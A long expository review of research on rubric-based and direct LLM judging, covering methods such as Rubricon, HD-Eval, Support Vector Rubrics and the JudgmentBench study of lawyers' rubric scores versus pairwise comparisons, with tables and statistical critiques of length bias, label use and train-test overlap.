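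To judge a pair of responses from RubricBench, GPT-5 mini scored each one separately, checking one criterion per call. A program then combined the marks, weighting critical criteria 5, major ones 3 and minor ones 1. Tkachenko and colleagues counted a comparison only if the two scores, which run from 0 to 1, differed by more than 0.10. Scoring every pair three times gave 3,441 comparisons, and Rubricon's scores differed by enough to count in 1,760 of them.

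Each method therefore had its own set of comparisons, and omitting the pairs that were difficult for a method could improve its result. The last column of the table adjusts for this by treating each omitted comparison as a coin toss. RRD is Shen and colleagues' method, which repeatedly splits broad criteria into narrower ones. The agent is OpenAI's Codex, with no restrictions on how it builds a rubric. OpenRubrics is a small model trained to write rubrics.

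| Method | Comparisons counted | Accuracy on these | Accuracy with coin tosses for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRubrics | 62% | 57.5% | 54.6% |
| RRD | 56% | 58.7% | 54.9% |
| Agent | 46% | 59.3% | 54.3% |
| Rubricon | 51% | 59.8% | 55.0% |

Rubricon's lead over the agent is half a point, with a standard error of 1.9 points on each figure. After the adjustment, all four methods are within a point of each other. The adjustment is somewhat harsh, since small score differences may still be informative. But even the unadjusted 59.8% is no higher than the 60.4% that Gemini-3-Pro achieved on all the pairs with a simple generated rubric, and far below the 82% to 85% that most judges reached with human criteria. Tkachenko and colleagues did not test the human criteria with their own scoring procedure, so the exact gap is unknown, but there is no sign that it has narrowed.

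The method worked better by another measure. On four other datasets, Tkachenko and colleagues ranked eight models' responses to each task by the generated rubric and by an expert's, then compared the rankings. The average Spearman correlation was 0.428 for Rubricon and 0.393 for RRD. Two rounds of adding and deleting criteria raised Rubricon's correlation from 0.364. Simply pooling the criteria from all five drafts, about 103 per task, raised it to 0.402.

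More sampling helped here, although it had not on RubricBench. Averaging over many criteria makes a ranking of eight responses less noisy, but it cannot add a requirement that is missing from all the drafts.

Rubricon's use of a strong and a weak model may also suit ordinary tasks better than RubricBench, where the losing response is often as polished as a stronger model's. For example, if GPT-5.1 usually assumed an interest rate and calculated the savings, while Llama more often asked for the rate, the criterion "asks for the missing interest rate" would have a negative e, and Rubricon would delete it.

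## Fitting criteria and weights to human judgements

Rubricon tests its criteria on example responses but does not use data on which responses people prefer. Improving a rubric without such data can make judges more consistent without making them agree more with people. When Han and Kim had Claude Opus 5.5 clarify the annotation guidelines of three datasets, five judges agreed more with each other but did not agree more with the human annotators.

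Other schemes use human judgements to choose the criteria, set their weights, or both. Comparing these schemes with direct judging is fair only if the direct judge is given the same human judgements.

### HD-Eval: a tree of criteria and a fitted merging model

*HD-Eval* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), from Peking University and Microsoft, describes a judge whose criteria form a tree. The results are dated because they mainly come from the original GPT-4, but the method is a clear example of how a decomposed judge can use human labels.

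The tree starts with the qualities that people rated in the dataset. For replies in a conversation, these were naturalness, coherence, engagingness and groundedness. A model splits each quality into a few narrower criteria, and GPT-4 scores every response from 1 to 5 on each criterion in a separate call. The prompt also names the quality the criterion belongs to, as context.

Next, HD-Eval fits a merging model to human ratings. In its simplest form, the model predicts a person's rating as

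rating = b₀ + b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + …,

where each a is GPT-4's score on one criterion and the b values are those that minimise the squared error on the labelled responses. In DnA-Eval, the judge states how much each criterion should count. Here the weights come from how people actually rated. Liu and colleagues mostly used a small neural network instead of this formula. A network can also learn interactions, for instance that a lively style stops helping when the facts are wrong.

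The third step finds the criteria that matter most. The program shuffles one criterion's scores among the responses and measures how much worse the merging model's predictions become. It then splits the criteria with the largest effect again, stopping when the tree has three layers. Liu and colleagues call this step pruning, although the less important criteria stay in the merging model but aren't split further.

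Shuffling can underrate criteria that overlap. If "factual accuracy" and "factual consistency" have nearly the same scores, the merging model can rely on one when the program shuffles the other, so both look unimportant. Overlap was likely here, since the 31 criteria in the finished tree for conversations include one for spelling, one for punctuation and one for both together.

### Gains and labels

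Liu and colleagues kept half of each dataset for testing and fitted the merging model to either all or half of the rest. The table lists Pearson's r and then Spearman's rho for the correlation with human ratings. The last two datasets contain short descriptions of restaurants and hotels, generated by programs from structured data.

| Dataset | GPT-4, direct | HD-Eval, 25% of labels | HD-Eval, 50% of labels |
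|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.538 / 0.513 | 0.598 / 0.529 | 0.617 / 0.535 |
| Topical-Chat (conversations) | 0.567 / 0.590 | 0.597 / 0.621 | 0.616 / 0.638 |
| SFRES (restaurants) | 0.414 / 0.347 | 0.453 / 0.363 | 0.470 / 0.389 |
| SFHOT (hotels) | 0.436 / 0.364 | 0.494 / 0.420 | 0.510 / 0.432 |

Liu and colleagues report a 15% improvement in Pearson's r on SummEval. Spearman's rho rose by only 4%, with nearly all of the gain coming from coherence, and it fell slightly for consistency and fluency. Pearson's r depends on the spacing of the scores as well as their order, and a model fitted to minimise squared error learns the spacing that people use. Part of the improvement therefore comes from matching that spacing, which doesn't help a user who only wants to know which summary is best.

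The merging model learned from half of SummEval, which is 800 summaries. Three experts had rated each summary on four qualities, giving 9,600 ratings. *DecompEval* (2023) reports that the other two sets contain 1,181 restaurant texts and 875 hotel texts, so the halves are about 590 and 440 texts. Fewer labels may be enough, since Liu and colleagues found that the neural network needed only 5% of the data on Topical-Chat. They describe this kind of alignment as rather superficial.

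The quality of the labels matters more. SummEval also includes crowdworker ratings, and their average correlation with the experts' ratings was between −0.01 and 0.07 on each of the four qualities. A merging model fitted to the crowdworker ratings would have learned almost nothing about the experts' judgement.

The choice of merging model also affects the results. A decision tree fitted to half of the labels did worse than GPT-4's direct scores on all three datasets where Liu and colleagues tried it. On Topical-Chat, the simple formula did worse than direct scoring when fitted to a quarter of the labels (0.495 compared with 0.567), but caught up when fitted to half. With 31 criteria and few examples, a formula can easily fit chance patterns in the data.

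Factual correctness and content richness were among the criteria that mattered most on Topical-Chat, and they mattered for all four qualities. People who found a reply informative apparently also rated it as more natural, a halo effect. A merging model fitted to these ratings reproduces the effect, which raises its agreement with people but means that its "naturalness" score partly measures something other than naturalness.

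Liu and colleagues also compare HD-Eval's agreement with the experts to the experts' agreement with each other. HD-Eval correlated with the experts' average rating at 0.668 for coherence and 0.619 for relevance, while pairs of experts correlated at 0.645 and 0.537. This comparison favours HD-Eval, because the average of three experts' ratings is less noisy than a single expert's and therefore easier to predict. Even so, pairs of experts correlated much more strongly on consistency, at 0.913 against 0.604 for HD-Eval.

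With Llama 2 70B as the judge, the fitted model raised the average Pearson correlation on SummEval from 0.29 to 0.40. This gain is larger than GPT-4's, but 0.40 is still below the correlation GPT-4 reached using direct scores and no labels.

### Support Vector Rubrics: criteria learned from preferences

HD-Eval needs a new tree and new labels for each kind of task, which is impractical for a general assistant. Support Vector Rubrics, which Sun and colleagues published in June 2026, instead builds one bank of criteria for all requests. It learns from pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other.

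The pairs come from HelpSteer3, a public dataset of human preferences covering general requests, coding, science and several languages. Sun and colleagues used 36,591 pairs and held out 5% to monitor training. They write that the method doesn't use human annotations, but this can only refer to the criteria, since people supplied the preferences.

The method has four parts:

- **Finding criteria.** GPT-OSS-120B reads a request with both responses, is told which one people preferred, and proposes two to six criteria that the preferred response meets better. The usual prompt asks what makes a good response, whereas this one asks what separates these two. After the removal of duplicates, the bank holds 1,024 criteria.
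- **Selecting and weighting them.** A small neural network reads the words of a request and selects the few criteria that apply. Each criterion also has a fixed weight, the same for all requests. The program fits both to the preferences.
- **Searching for weak points.** The program collects the pairs that the current criteria get wrong or only narrowly right. GPT-OSS-120B writes a further response for each, one that looks plausible but is worse than the preferred one, and then proposes new criteria from these difficult cases. The scheme takes its name from support vectors, which in an older type of classifier are the training examples closest to the boundary between two classes.
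- **Pruning.** The program drops criteria that have little weight, that it rarely selects and that help with few difficult pairs. It also drops near-duplicates.

Sun and colleagues ran three rounds of this. To judge a new pair, the method selects six criteria from the request alone, and the judge marks both responses on all six in a single call. For each criterion, it gives each response a pass or fail and says which is better. The difference in passes counts 1, 0 or −1, and the preference adds or subtracts 0.25, which gives a score z. The merged result is

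F = α₁w₁z₁ + α₂w₂z₂ + …,

where α measures how relevant the criterion is to this request and w is its fixed weight. Response A wins if F is positive.

Suppose a user asks for a short email, and the method selects three criteria (the numbers are invented):

| Criterion | α | w | A | B | Better | z | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds nothing that the user did not request | 0.5 | 2 | Pass | Fail | A | 1.25 | 1.25 |
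| Has a polite tone | 0.3 | 1 | Pass | Pass | B | −0.25 | −0.075 |
| Covers the topic fully | 0.2 | 1 | Fail | Pass | B | −1.25 | −0.25 |

F is 0.925, so A wins even though B is better on two of the three criteria. If people preferred A, the training penalty for the pair is log(1 + e^−F), which is 0.33 here. If they preferred B, the sign of F would change and the penalty would be 1.26. The program would then lower the weight of the first criterion or select it less often for such requests.

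### The result on RubricBench

GPT-OSS-120B chose the preferred response in 82.8% of RubricBench pairs when it judged with the criteria from Support Vector Rubrics. It reached 59.0% with criteria it wrote itself and 83.1% with the human-written ones. Support Vector Rubrics therefore narrowed this gap from 24.1 points to 0.3. Four judges not used in training reached 77.4% to 82.4% with the same bank of criteria.

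The improvement was much smaller on other benchmarks. The table gives GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy, averaged over the categories of each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Direct | Own criteria | Support Vector Rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 55.2 | 59.0 | 82.8 |
| RewardBench | 93.7 | 82.2 | 91.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | 80.5 | 78.7 | 81.5 |
| RM-Bench | 88.9 | 73.3 | 91.6 |

Across all categories of the last three benchmarks, the learned criteria beat direct judging by 0.2 points and avoided the large losses that generated criteria caused. They also improved instruction following on RewardBench 2 from 67.5% to 81.9%, but lowered accuracy on safety from 83.3% to 72.4%. The method added 28 points on one benchmark and almost nothing on three others.

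The accuracy seems to come mostly from one criterion rather than from merging several carefully. With only the top criterion for each request, accuracy on RubricBench was still 81.5%. With six equally weighted criteria, it fell to 64.3%. If the top criterion were right 81.5% of the time and the other five were coin tosses, six equal votes would be right about 60% of the time. The other five criteria therefore contributed very little, and the weights mainly kept them from outvoting the first, so this is hardly decomposed judging any more.

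Many of the criteria are also unlikely to suit the requests. About a quarter of RubricBench is coding, but criteria about code account for only 32 of the 45,693 selections that Sun and colleagues report for the benchmark. The judge was still 83.4% accurate on coding, so it must have reached these verdicts mainly with criteria about other things. Criteria about safety account for 14,603 selections, although only 7% of the pairs concern safety. Six criteria for each of the 1,147 pairs would make only 6,882 selections, so the counts must include something else. One of the highly weighted science criteria requires the formula for hitting exactly two of four shots, which fits a single exercise.

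The judge was wrong on 197 pairs with the learned criteria and on 194 with the human ones, but it was wrong on only 42 of these with both. If the errors were independent, the expected overlap would be 33 pairs. The correlation between the errors is only 0.05, even though the same model judged the same pairs and difficult pairs should normally be difficult with either rubric. Sun and colleagues take the low overlap as a sign that their criteria capture independent information.

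A possible explanation is that Support Vector Rubrics learned to recognise RubricBench's traps, such as a losing response that is longer or looks more polished. It trains mainly on pairs that ordinary criteria misjudge, which probably contain similar traps. A general criterion such as "adds nothing that the user did not request" could then pick the right response in a coding pair without any check of the code. This would be useful where such traps are common, but it would not mean that the model had learned to write the criteria an expert would write.

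Sun and colleagues do not report two simple baselines that could test this explanation: a judge that always chooses the shorter response, and one that applies the same single criterion to every request.

### Overlap between training and test data

RubricBench is not a fully independent test of this method, because Zhang and colleagues took some of its pairs from HelpSteer3, which is also the source of Sun and colleagues' training data.

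Sun and colleagues removed 1,868 of 38,459 training examples (4.86%) because they shared a run of 13 words or word fragments with at least one of their test benchmarks. This filter should have caught most direct copies, but it could miss short requests, such as the nine-word RubricBench question about savings over 30 years, if it compared only the requests.

The two sets would be related even if the filter were perfect, because the HelpSteer3 pairs in both come from the same annotation project. They share its instructions and probably many of its annotators and response models. Weights fitted to one part of HelpSteer3 should therefore predict preferences in another part better than they predict other people's preferences. The human-written criteria did not have this advantage, because their writers worked only from the request.

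Accuracy for each of RubricBench's sources would show how much this matters. If it were about 83% on pairs from HelpSteer3 and much lower on the rest, most of the gain would come from knowing the dataset. The small gains on other benchmarks make this plausible, but those benchmarks also contain fewer traps, which could also explain the small gains.

### Labels or decomposition?

HD-Eval and Support Vector Rubrics both compare a decomposed judge that has learned from human labels with a direct judge that has not. Marcheggiani and colleagues (2026) question such comparisons in *Does task decomposition improve automatic NLG evaluation?* (NLG is natural language generation). They found no gain from decomposition over a fair baseline and traced earlier gains to human training labels.

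This can't explain every gain, because Branch-Solve-Merge and DnA-Eval did not learn from labels. Their improvements more likely come from extra calls and fewer ties. For schemes that do use labels, the question could be settled by testing a direct judge and a decomposed judge built on the same model, each with and without the same labels.

If labels explain the whole difference, the two judges with labels should agree with people equally well. If decomposition helps by itself, the decomposed judge should agree with people more than the direct judge does, both with and without labels. Decomposition may instead help only when there are labels, because a list of criteria is of little use without knowing how much each one counts.

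Liu and colleagues tested HD-Eval with parts of the method removed, and their results come close to these four judges. The table shows Pearson correlations.

| Dataset | Direct | Direct with labels | Decomposed | Decomposed with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 0.538 | 0.576 | 0.555 | 0.617 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.567 | 0.535 | 0.600 | 0.616 |
| SFHOT | 0.436 | 0.448 | 0.406 | 0.510 |

"Direct with labels" is a merging model fitted only to GPT-4's scores for the original qualities. "Decomposed" is a plain average over the whole tree.

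On SummEval, HD-Eval's total gain is 0.079. Labels alone add 0.038, decomposition alone adds 0.017, and the remaining 0.024 appears only when the two are combined. On SFHOT, decomposition lowered the correlation by 0.030 without labels but raised it by 0.062 with them. Taken at face value, these figures show that labels do not explain the whole gain, since decomposition added between 0.041 and 0.081 when the judges with and without it both had labels.

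The evidence is weaker than it looks, though. With about 440 test items, the gain of 0.062 on SFHOT is only about 1.7 standard errors if the two judges' results correlate at 0.5. The plain average also depends on labels, because Liu and colleagues had used them to decide which criteria to split.

The direct judge with labels is also a poor baseline. On Topical-Chat, labels lowered its correlation from 0.567 to 0.535, although a well-fitted model should at worst have left the scores roughly unchanged. A merging model can do little with a direct judge's score, since multiplying a single score by a positive weight and adding a constant changes neither Pearson's r nor the ranking. For the direct judge, the merging model had only a few scores to combine, compared with 31 in the full tree for conversations.

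For a fair comparison, the direct judge must also receive the human labels in a form it can use. The simplest way is to put rated examples in its prompt, but developers can also train it on them. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) instead uses a statistical model of the systematic differences between human and model judgements. In tests with six judges on requests from BigGen Bench and Chatbot Arena, this method brought the judges closer to human annotators using only a few labelled examples. So a direct judge can benefit from labels without a list of criteria.

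Another control would be to ask GPT-4 for an overall score using 31 differently worded prompts and fit the same merging model to the 31 scores. This judge would use the same number of calls, inputs and labels as HD-Eval, but no separate criteria. If it did as well as HD-Eval, the criteria would have added nothing beyond averaging and a finer scale.

The Support Vector Rubrics experiment doesn't include a direct judge trained on the same labels, which would mean training GPT-OSS-120B itself on the HelpSteer3 pairs and having it judge directly. The closest substitute is Skywork-Reward-V2, a small model trained on human preferences to give each response a single score. It reached only 61.0% on RubricBench, which seems to favour the learned criteria, but it averaged 90.3% on the other three benchmarks, compared with 87.2% for Support Vector Rubrics. Skywork-Reward-V2 is also a different model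 with different training data.

RocketEval has the same gap, because only its checklist judge gets the labels. Fitted weights helped fewer than half of its small judges on MT-Bench, so labels don't guarantee an improvement for decomposed judges either.

If the judges are right on about 70% of pairs and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the test would need about 1,800 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference in accuracy between the two judges with labels. It would need about 3,700 pairs to have the same chance of detecting that decomposition helps 3 points more with labels than without. The annotators who label the test pairs should also be different from those who supplied the judges' labels, so that a judge can't score higher just by learning one group's habits.

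## JudgmentBench: lawyers' rubric scores against their direct comparisons

In most of the experiments so far, a model wrote the criteria, did the scoring or both. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study by researchers at Stanford University and the companies Snorkel AI and Harvey, tests whether scoring by criteria loses information even when experts write the criteria and do the scoring. When lawyers compared two legal documents directly, they chose the one meant to be better 67% of the time. When they scored the documents with expert-written rubrics, the one meant to be better scored higher only 54% of the time.

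The two methods differed in more than the use of criteria, however, and the better documents were almost always the longer ones.

### Documents written at three levels

Comparing two judging methods requires a standard that does not depend on either. Legal writing has no obvious one, since a strong brief can lose on bad facts. The researchers therefore had a model write documents of deliberately different quality, then checked which method ranked them in the intended order.

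The 30 tasks come from BigLaw Bench, Harvey's private collection of tasks typical of large law firms. One task is to find the provisions in a services agreement that a change of control would trigger. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents at three levels: excellent, good and intermediate. The prompts differed only in the level they requested for six qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance). The model wrote 50 versions per task and level, so the results do not depend on one unusually good or bad document.

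The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one document from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared the three possible pairs. Lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task. The rubrics have 2 to 26 criteria, about 13 on average. Documents gain points for content, structure and style, and lose points for faults such as invented facts. In the direct comparisons, the lawyers picked the better document and could not declare a tie.

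| | Direct comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements | 1,530 | 1,539 |
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the higher-level document | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The difference in win rates is 12.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.7 to 18.6. (Equal rubric totals count as half a win.)

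The time saved by direct comparison depends on the number of documents. Both methods needed three judgements per task here, but at these speeds, comparing every pair of ten documents would take 86 minutes, while scoring all ten with rubrics would take 47. Comparing every pair is slower with six or more documents, although a good ranking does not require every pair.

### How a 67% win rate becomes a correlation of 0.908

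The same comparisons produced a rank correlation of 0.908, which seems almost perfect, and a win rate of 67%, which is closer to chance (50%) than to certainty. The win rate measures single judgements, whereas the researchers calculated the correlation after pooling the judgements of about 17 lawyers per task.

Suppose each lawyer independently picks the better of two documents with probability 0.669. The majority of 17 lawyers is then right 93% of the time. If the probability is instead 0.542, the rubric's win rate, the majority is right 64% of the time. Pooling therefore widens the gap from 13 percentage points to 29.

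Ranking only three levels exaggerates the contrast further. Without ties, Spearman's rho can take just four values: 1 for the intended order, 0.5 if two neighbours swap places, −0.5 if the top or bottom level moves to the opposite end, and −1 for the reverse order. If 25 of the 30 tasks came out in the intended order and the other five had one swap between neighbours, the mean would be 0.917. Random orders would average 0, so the rubrics' 0.150 is close to what guessing would give.

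Pooling had the same effect in an early study of law exams. As Nagl reports in *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, Klein and Hart had 17 US law professors grade the same essays without a scoring guide in 1968. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, but the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of k graders,

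kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

gives the same 0.96 for r = 0.58 and k = 17.

Single comparisons in *JudgmentBench* were much less dependable. Two lawyers who compared the same two levels on the same task favoured the same level only 55.3% of the time, though they were usually comparing different documents. A developer who can afford only one lawyer per pair should therefore rely on the win rates. Direct comparison has a further advantage when there are many lawyers, because pooling their rubric scores cannot correct a rubric that gives the most points to the wrong level.

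### Why comparing might work better

The researchers suggest two explanations. The first is that comparing two documents is easier than scoring one. The psychologist Louis Thurstone made this argument about human judgement in 1927, and others later applied it to marking essays. Markers compare pairs of essays, and a statistical model turns their choices into a ranking. Sims and colleagues found in 2020 that novice and experienced markers can be about equally reliable with this method.

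The second explanation is that lawyers recognise qualities such as persuasive force and strategic judgement but find them hard to list in advance. Scoring by criteria would then miss part of what makes a document good, however carefully the lawyers scored it.

The results by experience fit the first explanation better. The win rate fell from about 74% for lawyers with up to seven years' experience to 68% for those with 8 to 15 years, 64% for those with 16 to 19 and 56% for those with 20 or more. If comparisons captured expertise that no list contains, senior lawyers should have done best at them. Only seven lawyers were in the most senior group, so the decline could be partly due to chance. It could also mean senior lawyers disagreed with the intended order.

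Nagl's review cites evidence from earlier research on marking that rubrics raise agreement between markers, especially when the rubrics are specific to the task and come with examples or training. In one German mock exam, a point scheme reduced the spread of grades for a script from 5.25 to 2.94 points. The earlier research does not show that criteria make human judgement worse. In *JudgmentBench*, though, the lawyers' rubric scores barely followed the intended order, despite a moderate reliability of 0.442 on documents that several lawyers scored.

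Research on marking has also found halo effects, but these cannot easily explain why the rubrics did badly here. If lawyers had scored every criterion by their overall impression, the rubric totals should have ranked the responses in much the same order as the direct comparisons did.

### The longer document

A judge that always picked the longer document would have recovered the intended order in 99.3% of the comparisons. The typical excellent document was about twice as long as the intermediate one for the same task.

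To estimate the effect of length, the researchers asked 12 of the lawyers to repeat 300 comparisons with the length difference reversed. The excellent document stayed the same, but the model rewrote the other document to be longer than the excellent one by as much as it had been shorter. For example, if the excellent document had 2,000 words and the intermediate one 1,000, the new version had about 3,000. The excellent document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

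The researchers split the original advantage into a part L that goes with length and a part Q that does not:

before = 0.5 + Q + L = 0.703

after = 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

This gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070, so length accounts for about 66% of the 20.3-point advantage over chance. The model predicts a win rate of 57.0% when the documents are of equal length. The 95% confidence interval for Q is wide, from 0.7 to 13.2 points.

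The 66% is a share of the comparisons' advantage over chance, not of the gap between comparisons and rubrics. Removing that share from all 1,530 comparisons would lower their win rate from 66.9% to about 55.8%, only slightly above the rubrics' 54.2%. But rubric scores may also depend on length, since a longer document has more chances to meet a criterion. The researchers did not repeat the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed.

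The estimate also assumes that rewriting changed only the length. If the longer versions contained more useful analysis, the lawyers had a good reason to prefer them, so 66% overstates any bias towards length itself. It understates the bias if the extra words were mostly padding. In the original comparisons, the lawyers did not favour the excellent document more when the difference in length was larger.

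Length also makes the results for language models hard to interpret. All eight models tested as judges recovered the intended order better with direct comparisons than with rubrics. The table shows the win rates for four of them.

| Judge | Direct comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
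| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

The two Claude models matched the intended order far more often than the lawyers did. They may have been better at noticing quality, or they may have favoured longer documents more. A high win rate here does not mean high agreement with lawyers. The researchers measured that agreement for two of the judges by correlating their rankings of the levels for each task with the lawyers' rankings. The mean correlation for GPT-5.4 was 0.375 with comparisons and 0.200 with rubrics, and for GPT-5.4-mini it was 0.611 and 0.242. The smaller model agreed more with the lawyers, but its choices were also easier to predict from surface features such as word count and the number of headings.

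### What the rubrics measured

The rubrics rarely distinguished between the levels. When the researchers compared the scores of documents from different levels on each criterion that awards points, both documents received the same number of points about three quarters of the time. The excellent document received more points than the intermediate one in 14.1% of cases and fewer in 10.5%. On a rubric with 13 such criteria, the excellent document would on average be ahead on 1.8 and behind on 1.4, a lead of less than half a criterion.

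The criteria had some relevance to the intended differences. In a sample of five rubrics, 80% of the criteria concerned one of the six qualities, mostly completeness. Opus 4.6 may have covered the required points even when it wrote at the intermediate level. The rubrics did better on litigation tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.429, than on transactional ones, where it was −0.094. Direct comparisons had similar win rates on both. The content of particular rubrics probably matters, because if scoring by criteria were the whole problem, the rubrics should have done about equally badly on both kinds of task.

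GPT-5.4 awarded an average of 9.4 points to intermediate documents, 9.9 to good ones and 10.3 to excellent ones, but its average penalties also rose, from 1.9 points to 2.3 and 3.0. The excellent documents therefore had the lowest average total, 7.3 points. The table shows how many of the 90 pairs of levels (three for each task) were ranked in the intended order after pooling.

| Judge | Rubric | Rubric without penalties | Direct comparison |
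|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 51 | 54 | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33 | 64 | 64 |

Removing the penalties closed the whole gap between the two methods for GPT-5.4 but made little difference for the lawyers. The penalties may still have been correct. Longer documents have more room for invented facts and irrelevant material, and if GPT-5.4 correctly identified such faults, the intended order overstated the quality of the excellent documents.

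The choice of documents may also have favoured direct comparison. Before the study, an experienced lawyer reviewed the documents, and GPT-5.4 compared pairs from neighbouring levels to confirm that it could tell them apart. It chose the higher-level document in 69 of 100 pairs in one set and 67 of 100 in the other. The researchers do not report a similar check with the rubrics.

Nagl objects that the levels changed all six qualities together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are good at detecting that. The researchers partly tested this by generating documents strong on some of the six qualities and weak on others. GPT-5.4's win rates were 58% for comparisons and 45% for rubrics, so the gap remained. Lawyers did not judge these documents.

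### One response at a time or two

The lawyers scored one document at a time with the rubrics but saw two side by side in the comparisons. *JudgmentBench* therefore changes both whether the judge uses criteria and whether the judge sees one document or two. Separating their effects would require two more tests, one in which lawyers give each document a single overall grade and one in which they compare two documents on each criterion.

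Experiments with language models show that the format can matter a lot by itself. In *MENLO*, by Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025), eight judges graded how natural and appropriate responses were in 47 language varieties. They always judged directly, giving each response one overall grade from 1 to 5. They graded the two responses to a request either separately or in the same prompt, with or without a guideline that described each grade. The table shows how often the grades matched people's preferences, including ties, averaged over the eight judges.

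| | Without guideline | With guideline |
|---|---|---|
| One response at a time | 39.1% | 41.5% |
| Both responses together | 55.8% | 56.8% |

Seeing both responses added 15 to 17 points, while the guideline added 1 to 2. Fewer ties may explain some of the gain, but the grades also matched people's grades more closely. Seeing both responses can therefore, by itself, produce a larger gap than the 12.7 points between the lawyers' two methods, although people may benefit from it less than these models did.

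*CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) tested both formats with generated criteria. Its judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, predicted people's preferences on 3,785 pairs of programming responses. When it judged each pair directly, it was right 60.4% of the time. When it scored each response separately on generated criteria and a program compared the weighted sums, accuracy was lower, at 55.0%. When it compared the two responses on each criterion and then gave an overall verdict, accuracy was 61.8%, slightly higher than with direct judging.

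With the switch to pairs, the result went from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 1.4. The merging rule also changed, from a weighted sum to a verdict by the model, so the switch to pairs may not explain the whole improvement. If the two judges' results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the 1.4-point gain is about 0.8 points, so the gain could be due to chance.

The same experiment included a control that most tests of fitted schemes lack. The researchers gave both kinds of judge a summary of how the judge's verdicts differed from people's on a separate set of pairs. This raised the direct judge to 64.4% and the full decomposed method, which also discards verdicts that change with the order of the responses, to 66.3%. Most of the 5.9-point improvement over the original direct judge therefore did not require separate criteria.

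Pointwise rubrics can also work well. In *Grading Machines*, by Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues (2026), a model's grades for law exams correlated at up to 0.93 with the professor's when it used a detailed rubric. According to Nagl, the correlations over four exams ranged from 0.78 to 0.93 with the professor's rubric and from 0.66 to 0.80 with a bare prompt. Neither scoring each part of the rubric separately nor using the rubric to compare pairs of answers improved on this. A professor's rubric presumably reflects what that professor rewards, so the criteria matched the standard, the professor's own grades, much better than they did in *JudgmentBench*.

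### Comparing pairs on each criterion

Branch-Solve-Merge and DnA-Eval show the judge both responses when it scores a criterion, so the poor result for the lawyers' rubrics does not apply to them directly. That result is more relevant to checklists that a judge applies to one response at a time.

Comparing pairs on each criterion could also recover some of the information that the lawyers' rubrics lost. For example, two documents might both identify the provision that a change of control would trigger, but only one might explain what the client should do about it. A yes/no criterion for identifying the provision gives both the same mark, but comparing them on that criterion can favour the more useful document.

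The judge may prefer the longer document on every criterion, and adding more criteria would not remove that bias. A pairwise rubric could then match the intended order in *JudgmentBench* very well by rewarding length, so a fair test would need documents of similar length.

Guha (2026) introduced LegalBench2, which avoids criteria altogether and ranks responses to legal tasks by experts' pairwise preferences, on the grounds that legal quality is a matter of degree and that experts can reasonably disagree about it. But as Nagl points out, a preference alone does not show a student what was missing or whether an answer deserves to pass. *JudgmentBench* suggests using rubrics to inform a direct comparison instead of adding up the scores, much as T-Tech did when it gave its judge a checklist as guidance. The study did not test this with the lawyers.
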